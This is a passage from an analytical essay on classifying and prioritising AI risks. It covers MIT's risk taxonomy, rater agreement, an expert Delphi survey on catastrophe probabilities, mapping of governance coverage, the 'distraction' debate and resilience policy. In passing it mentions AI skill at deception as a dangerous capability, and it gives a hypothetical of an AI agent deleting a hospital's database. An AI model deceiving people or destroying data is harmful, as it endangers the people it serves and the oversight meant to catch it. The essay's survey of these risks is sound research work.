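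By that stricter standard, the MIT domains have done well. Researchers have used them to classify news stories, incidents and developers' warnings, and to organise a survey of experts. *RiskNet* (2026), a large dataset of AI incidents from the news, labels each incident with one or more MIT domains, a cause, and one of the four risk levels in the EU's AI Act. The risk level can help a company work out its legal duties, but it describes how dangerous a use of AI is, not what went wrong.

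Shared categories let people compare studies only if everyone uses the same version. *RiskNet* drops the "other" option from the labels for cause, which leaves eight combinations instead of 27. In the repository, roughly half of the coded risks have "other" for at least one label. News reports usually contain more detail than an entry in a framework, so *RiskNet* may need the option less often. Even so, a person labelling the hospital's incident would have to blame either the nurses or the program.

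The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists fraud as subdomain 4.2 and cyberattacks and weapons as 4.3 on its website, but the published paper reverses the two numbers. Anyone who combined a dataset using the website's numbering with one using the paper's, and matched categories by number alone, could misclassify thousands of romance scams as weapons incidents.

### Whether different people choose the same category

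A taxonomy is of little use for counting if two careful people put the same case in different categories. Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two people disagree on 20% of cases and would disagree on 50% by chance, alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 0.6.

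For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two people separately sorted 150 of 1,331 incidents involving AI and children, using categories made for that study. Their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed. The hospital case would lead us to expect this, since most people could agree that an 85-year-old waited too long but might well disagree about whether the program, the nurses or the budget caused the wait. Taxonomies of causes may therefore be harder to apply consistently than taxonomies of harms, although one study of one kind of incident can't establish this.

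Some researchers now use a language model to sort incidents. Rao and colleagues had a model classify each incident three times and kept only the categories it assigned at least twice. This removes some random variation, but a model can give the same wrong answer three times. They placed the MIT repository's own risks in its domains using labels that people had already assigned.

Those human labels have had little testing. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that having two people extract and code every risk would have reduced the chance of error and bias, and that they have not formally tested whether outsiders can use their taxonomies reliably on new risks. They could do so without much difficulty by having several outsiders sort the same few hundred descriptions, including some as mixed as the hospital's, and checking which subdomains they confused.

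## Whether the neglected risks are the serious ones

Even if everyone used the same categories, they would still have to decide which risks to deal with first. Concentration of power, for example, hardly appears in the news or on Reddit. Neglecting it is a serious oversight if it could end democracy somewhere, but reasonable if it is a minor problem. Counting mentions can't show how serious a risk is, so researchers have asked experts how bad each one could be.

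### What 272 experts expected

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 people from 37 countries who work on AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

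The survey covered the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy, but each expert rated the severity only of risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. A risk given 20 points for catastrophic harm, 30 for severe, 30 for substantial and 20 for minor would have an expected severity of 3.5. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something the team considered comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy.

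The experts did this for two scenarios. In one, governments and companies carry on as they are. In the other, they take practical, cost-effective measures against AI risks. These five risks had the highest expected severity in the first scenario:

| Risk | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
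| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Weapons and cyberattacks are misuse. False information, which here means falsehoods that an AI produces or spreads without anyone intending it, is a kind of error. Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, could cause harm through misuse, misalignment or an accident. Competition and the concentration of power are outside the three categories. No form of bias is in the top five.

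The order of the five means little, because their scores are almost the same and the margins of error overlap. One disaster could also count under several headings. If a developer rushed out a model to beat a rival and a terrorist used it to make a biological weapon, that would count under three of the five.

In the second scenario, the experts still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. One was dangerous capabilities, and another was weapons and cyberattacks. The other three were concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm, which all fall outside bias, error and misuse. This suggests the experts thought ordinary precautions would leave a lot of structural risk. But the survey described the precautions only briefly, so different experts may have imagined different policies. Also, only 34 of them claimed expertise in environmental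 harm.

### Severity compared with concern

Because different people rated different risks, the ranking may partly reflect which specialists are most pessimistic. Another question avoided this problem by asking everyone to pick the three risks that most concerned them from the full list. If they had picked at random, 12.5% would have chosen each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the concentration of power (23.5%), large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%), dangerous capabilities (21.6%), and the loss of a shared reality (21.6%).

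Concentration of power did well on both questions, so it is the best-supported example of a serious risk that gets little public attention. Weapons and cyberattacks also did well on both, but few people would call them neglected.

Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but only twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about familiar risks outside their own field, or that the severity scale missed part of what concerned them. The second explanation is plausible, because the scale left out lost skills and loneliness as well as harm to AI systems. An expert who thought AI would leave millions less able to think for themselves would have struggled to record that as a severe harm.

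Some experts cared more about harm that was already happening. One chose unequal performance as a top concern because biased systems already influence court decisions and organ allocation. Another wasn't sure how to count such harm. Some formulas for estimating kidney function make certain groups of patients look healthier than they are, so those patients are less likely to get a transplant. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that their insurance wouldn't cover. The expert found the survey vague about whether to count all the resulting deaths or only those that the alternative would have prevented.

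### How far to trust the probabilities

The panel was probably more worried than AI experts in general. Of the 826 people the team invited directly or on a colleague's recommendation, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered or joined through professional networks. People who choose to work on a particular risk may also be especially worried about it. Nearly 80% of those who gave a region came from Europe or North America.

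Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but they set the threshold for a catastrophe at 800 million deaths instead of one million. Part of the gap may also come from who was answering, since specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

The financial threshold makes the survey's definition even broader. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of annual world output. On one reading, AI-assisted fraud that cost $21 billion a year for five years would qualify as a catastrophe, even if no single event stood out. Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

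The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing changes. The team warns in GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that these probabilities can't simply be combined. Eighteen independent risks of exactly 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but the chance would be 10% if all 18 depended on the same underlying disaster. The survey had no question about how the risks were connected.

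In the same press release, Neil Thompson of MIT says that people would find risks this high intolerable in aviation or nuclear power. The comparison is fair for the deadliest outcomes, but less convincing for a $100 billion loss spread over the world economy, which might come with much larger benefits.

Severity also isn't enough to decide what to work on. The survey didn't cover which measures would reduce each risk or what they would cost. A government might do more good by fixing a moderate problem than by spending the same money on a worse one it can't solve.

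### What laws and policies cover

The experts thought users and the general public were the most vulnerable to AI risks, and that governments and developers of general-purpose AI were the most responsible for reducing them. They rated the companies that supply computing power and data among the least vulnerable. Those who could reduce a risk may therefore have little to lose from it, so it can remain neglected even if experts agree it is serious. Laws can change this if they cover such risks.

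In April 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published an analysis of more than 1,000 laws, bills, standards and similar documents, which CSET announced in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated how well each document covered each of the 24 subdomains. According to CSET, the team chose it after a pilot that compared five models with six human reviewers on just six documents.

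The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists the subdomains that the most and the fewest documents covered:

| Most covered | Least covered |
|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Risks from several AI systems interacting |
| Unreliable systems | Devaluation of human effort |
| Loss of privacy | Concentration of power |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

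The second entry in the first column is doubtful. An earlier version of the results, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned readers to disregard the finding on governance failure because the model had applied the category incorrectly. More generally, the model tended to count documents as covering a risk when they only used the language of governance.

Concentration of power and environmental harm are the most interesting entries in the second column, because the experts thought both had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even if practical measures were taken. The first column doesn't match bias, error and misuse very well either, since it includes privacy and transparency. Lawmakers seem to write most about problems for which they already have a legal concept or technical standard.

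These results don't measure how well the law protects people. The archive contains only documents that deal directly with AI, so it would leave out a general competition law that a regulator could use against an AI company, or a pollution law that applies to every power station. Most of the documents are American, so Europe's rules have little influence on the totals. Many of the American documents are federal proposals that may never become law.

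*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored a smaller but more international collection of 21 laws, declarations and company policies on how they dealt with 29 risks. Scores ranged from 0 for no mention to 3 for specific rules with enforcement, and the average was 0.64. Alignment and control risks averaged 1.04, while economic risks averaged 0.30.

Anthropic's safety policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the EU's AI Act, but only 0.3 on economic risks, where Google DeepMind's scored 0. Franklin argues that this is because companies write rules for problems they already work on, and are unlikely to write binding rules against their own market power. Such policies are also voluntary, so a high score doesn't mean anyone can enforce them.

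These are one person's scores, and Franklin chose documents partly for their relevance to the most advanced AI, which would favour alignment. Still, both studies found that economic harm gets little coverage, despite using different methods and mostly different kinds of document.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company executives signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A *Nature* editorial soon replied that people should stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 response to the editorial, quotes it as describing "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American*. Some critics added that talk of extinction suited technology companies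 by making their products sound powerful and drawing attention away from what those products were doing.

The critics didn't all have the same present harms in mind. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. These are all forms of misuse. The paper objects that neither side pays enough attention to poorer countries. It argues that rich countries may try to prevent future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", including harm from the investments they make in the process.

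*Big bang, low bar* defends discussing extreme risks on the grounds that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a billion people has the same expected death toll as the certain death of a million. This is a good reason not to dismiss a danger just because it is unlikely. But it doesn't determine how much money to take from other problems, and nobody can check whether the probability is one in a thousand or one in a million.

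*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harm into steps, and finds most of them weak. One version holds that such talk increased hype and investment, which drew attention away from present harm. The paper argues that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and could also have caused the talk of extinction. It adds that more investment doesn't necessarily mean less attention to present harm. The paper takes another version more seriously, agreeing that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well distract people from current problems.

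Others deny that the two concerns have to compete. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social harm AI already causes could make existential risks worse, much as Kasirzadeh later did. If so, work on disinformation or surveillance could help with both. The two would still compete to some extent, because some projects help with only one, such as teaching a face recognition program to recognise darker skin, which does nothing to prevent a pandemic.

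Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* makes the opposite complaint, that many left-wing writers dismiss language models as word-guessing programs and so have little to say about what more capable AI would do to workers or democracy. On this view, critics who ignore advanced AI leave other people to decide what happens to it.

### Experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether talk of catastrophe makes ordinary readers care less about present harm. The three online experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 American and 1,500 British. Participants saw five headlines and opening lines about extinction, present harms, or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. They then rated what AI could do in the first experiment, how likely each outcome was and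 how much it would matter in the second, and all three in the third.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. "Clear" means the result remained significant after the researchers corrected for the large number of tests they ran.

| Rating | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, clear | +0.25, clear |
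| AI's ability to cause present harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, clear | +0.12, not clear |
| Likelihood of present harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not clear | +0.07, not clear |
| Impact of present harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not clear |

Only the borderline result in the last row supports the idea of distraction, and it disappeared in the repeat, the largest of the three experiments. Reading about extinction seems to make people more worried about extinction without making them less worried about other harms. Participants in every group also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. These results are good evidence against a simple version of the critics' argument, at least for people who have just read a few headlines.

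The ratings are much weaker evidence about funding and legislation, because participants could raise their scores for both kinds of harm without having to choose between them. A foundation with $10 million that gives $4 million to research on extinction has $6 million left for everything else, however worried its staff are about bias. Lawmakers have limited time in the same way. Also, only a few people make these decisions, and they may hear about extinction every week from colleagues and lobbyists.

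*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harm less visible, and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open questions. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* may be an example of such an agenda, since it dropped bias and privacy, partly to avoid repeating other bodies' work.

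Legislation can also change for reasons unrelated to public fears. *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026) describes how Colorado's AI law lost its ban on algorithmic discrimination and its impact assessment requirement after lobbying that apparently involved more than 150 industry lobbyists. Lobbying explains these changes more directly than distraction by talk of extinction does, although MacCleery campaigns for regulation and the article is an opinion piece.

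A better test would track grants, research jobs and bills starting before 2023 to see whether the number concerned with present harm grew more slowly once talk of extinction became common. Even then, the effect of that talk would be hard to isolate, because ChatGPT had made every kind of AI risk more prominent a few months earlier.

### Preparing without a ranking

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) propose an approach that relies less on knowing which risk is worst. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, somebody will always have a model without good safeguards, so society needs defences that work even then. They want a broad range of defences, including alignment, but call resilience "the most neglected component" and think it should become central. The essay also announces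 a new research organisation, STABL.

The American research institute RAND (2026) recommends making resilience the main goal of AI policy because experts disagree so strongly about the future. It defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made a similar case, noting that many existing approaches to managing AI risk focus on what models can do and how developers make them available.

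A hospital could keep copies of its records offline and train its staff to work without computers. This would help if a criminal attacked its network, an AI agent deleted its database, or a supplier withdrew a product. The managers wouldn't need to know which was most likely, or whether to call it misuse, error or something else. Similarly, a quick appeal to an official who can reverse a decision helps people whether a biased program or a careless clerk has wronged them.

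Kapoor and colleagues expect people and organisations to set the pace of change, a view also found in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They criticise people who expect superintelligence to sweep every institution aside, including opponents of AI who therefore see slowing AI down as the main defence. They also criticise people who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption. In their view, institutions provide stability but need serious reform.

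A government that invests in resilience still has to decide which shocks to prepare for, because its budget is limited and each measure helps with only some of them. A stock of vaccines, for example, won't help people who lose their jobs. Under this approach, hospitals, schools and local councils are also expected to pay for protection against products they didn't make, whereas the surveyed experts put most of the responsibility on developers and governments.

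The word "resilience" is becoming vague. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* consulted more than 50 experts, who could not entirely agree on a definition. Some meant restoring deleted files, and others meant avoiding dependence on a single model. The article also reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". That money could pay for a lot of useful protection, but a developer would also benefit if the public came to see coping with AI as mainly society's job.

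The approach works best for harms that people can recover from. Extinction is permanent, and a government or company that gained enough power through AI could weaken the courts, newspapers and elections meant to restrain it. Prevention matters more for these risks, and people still have to judge how likely each one is.
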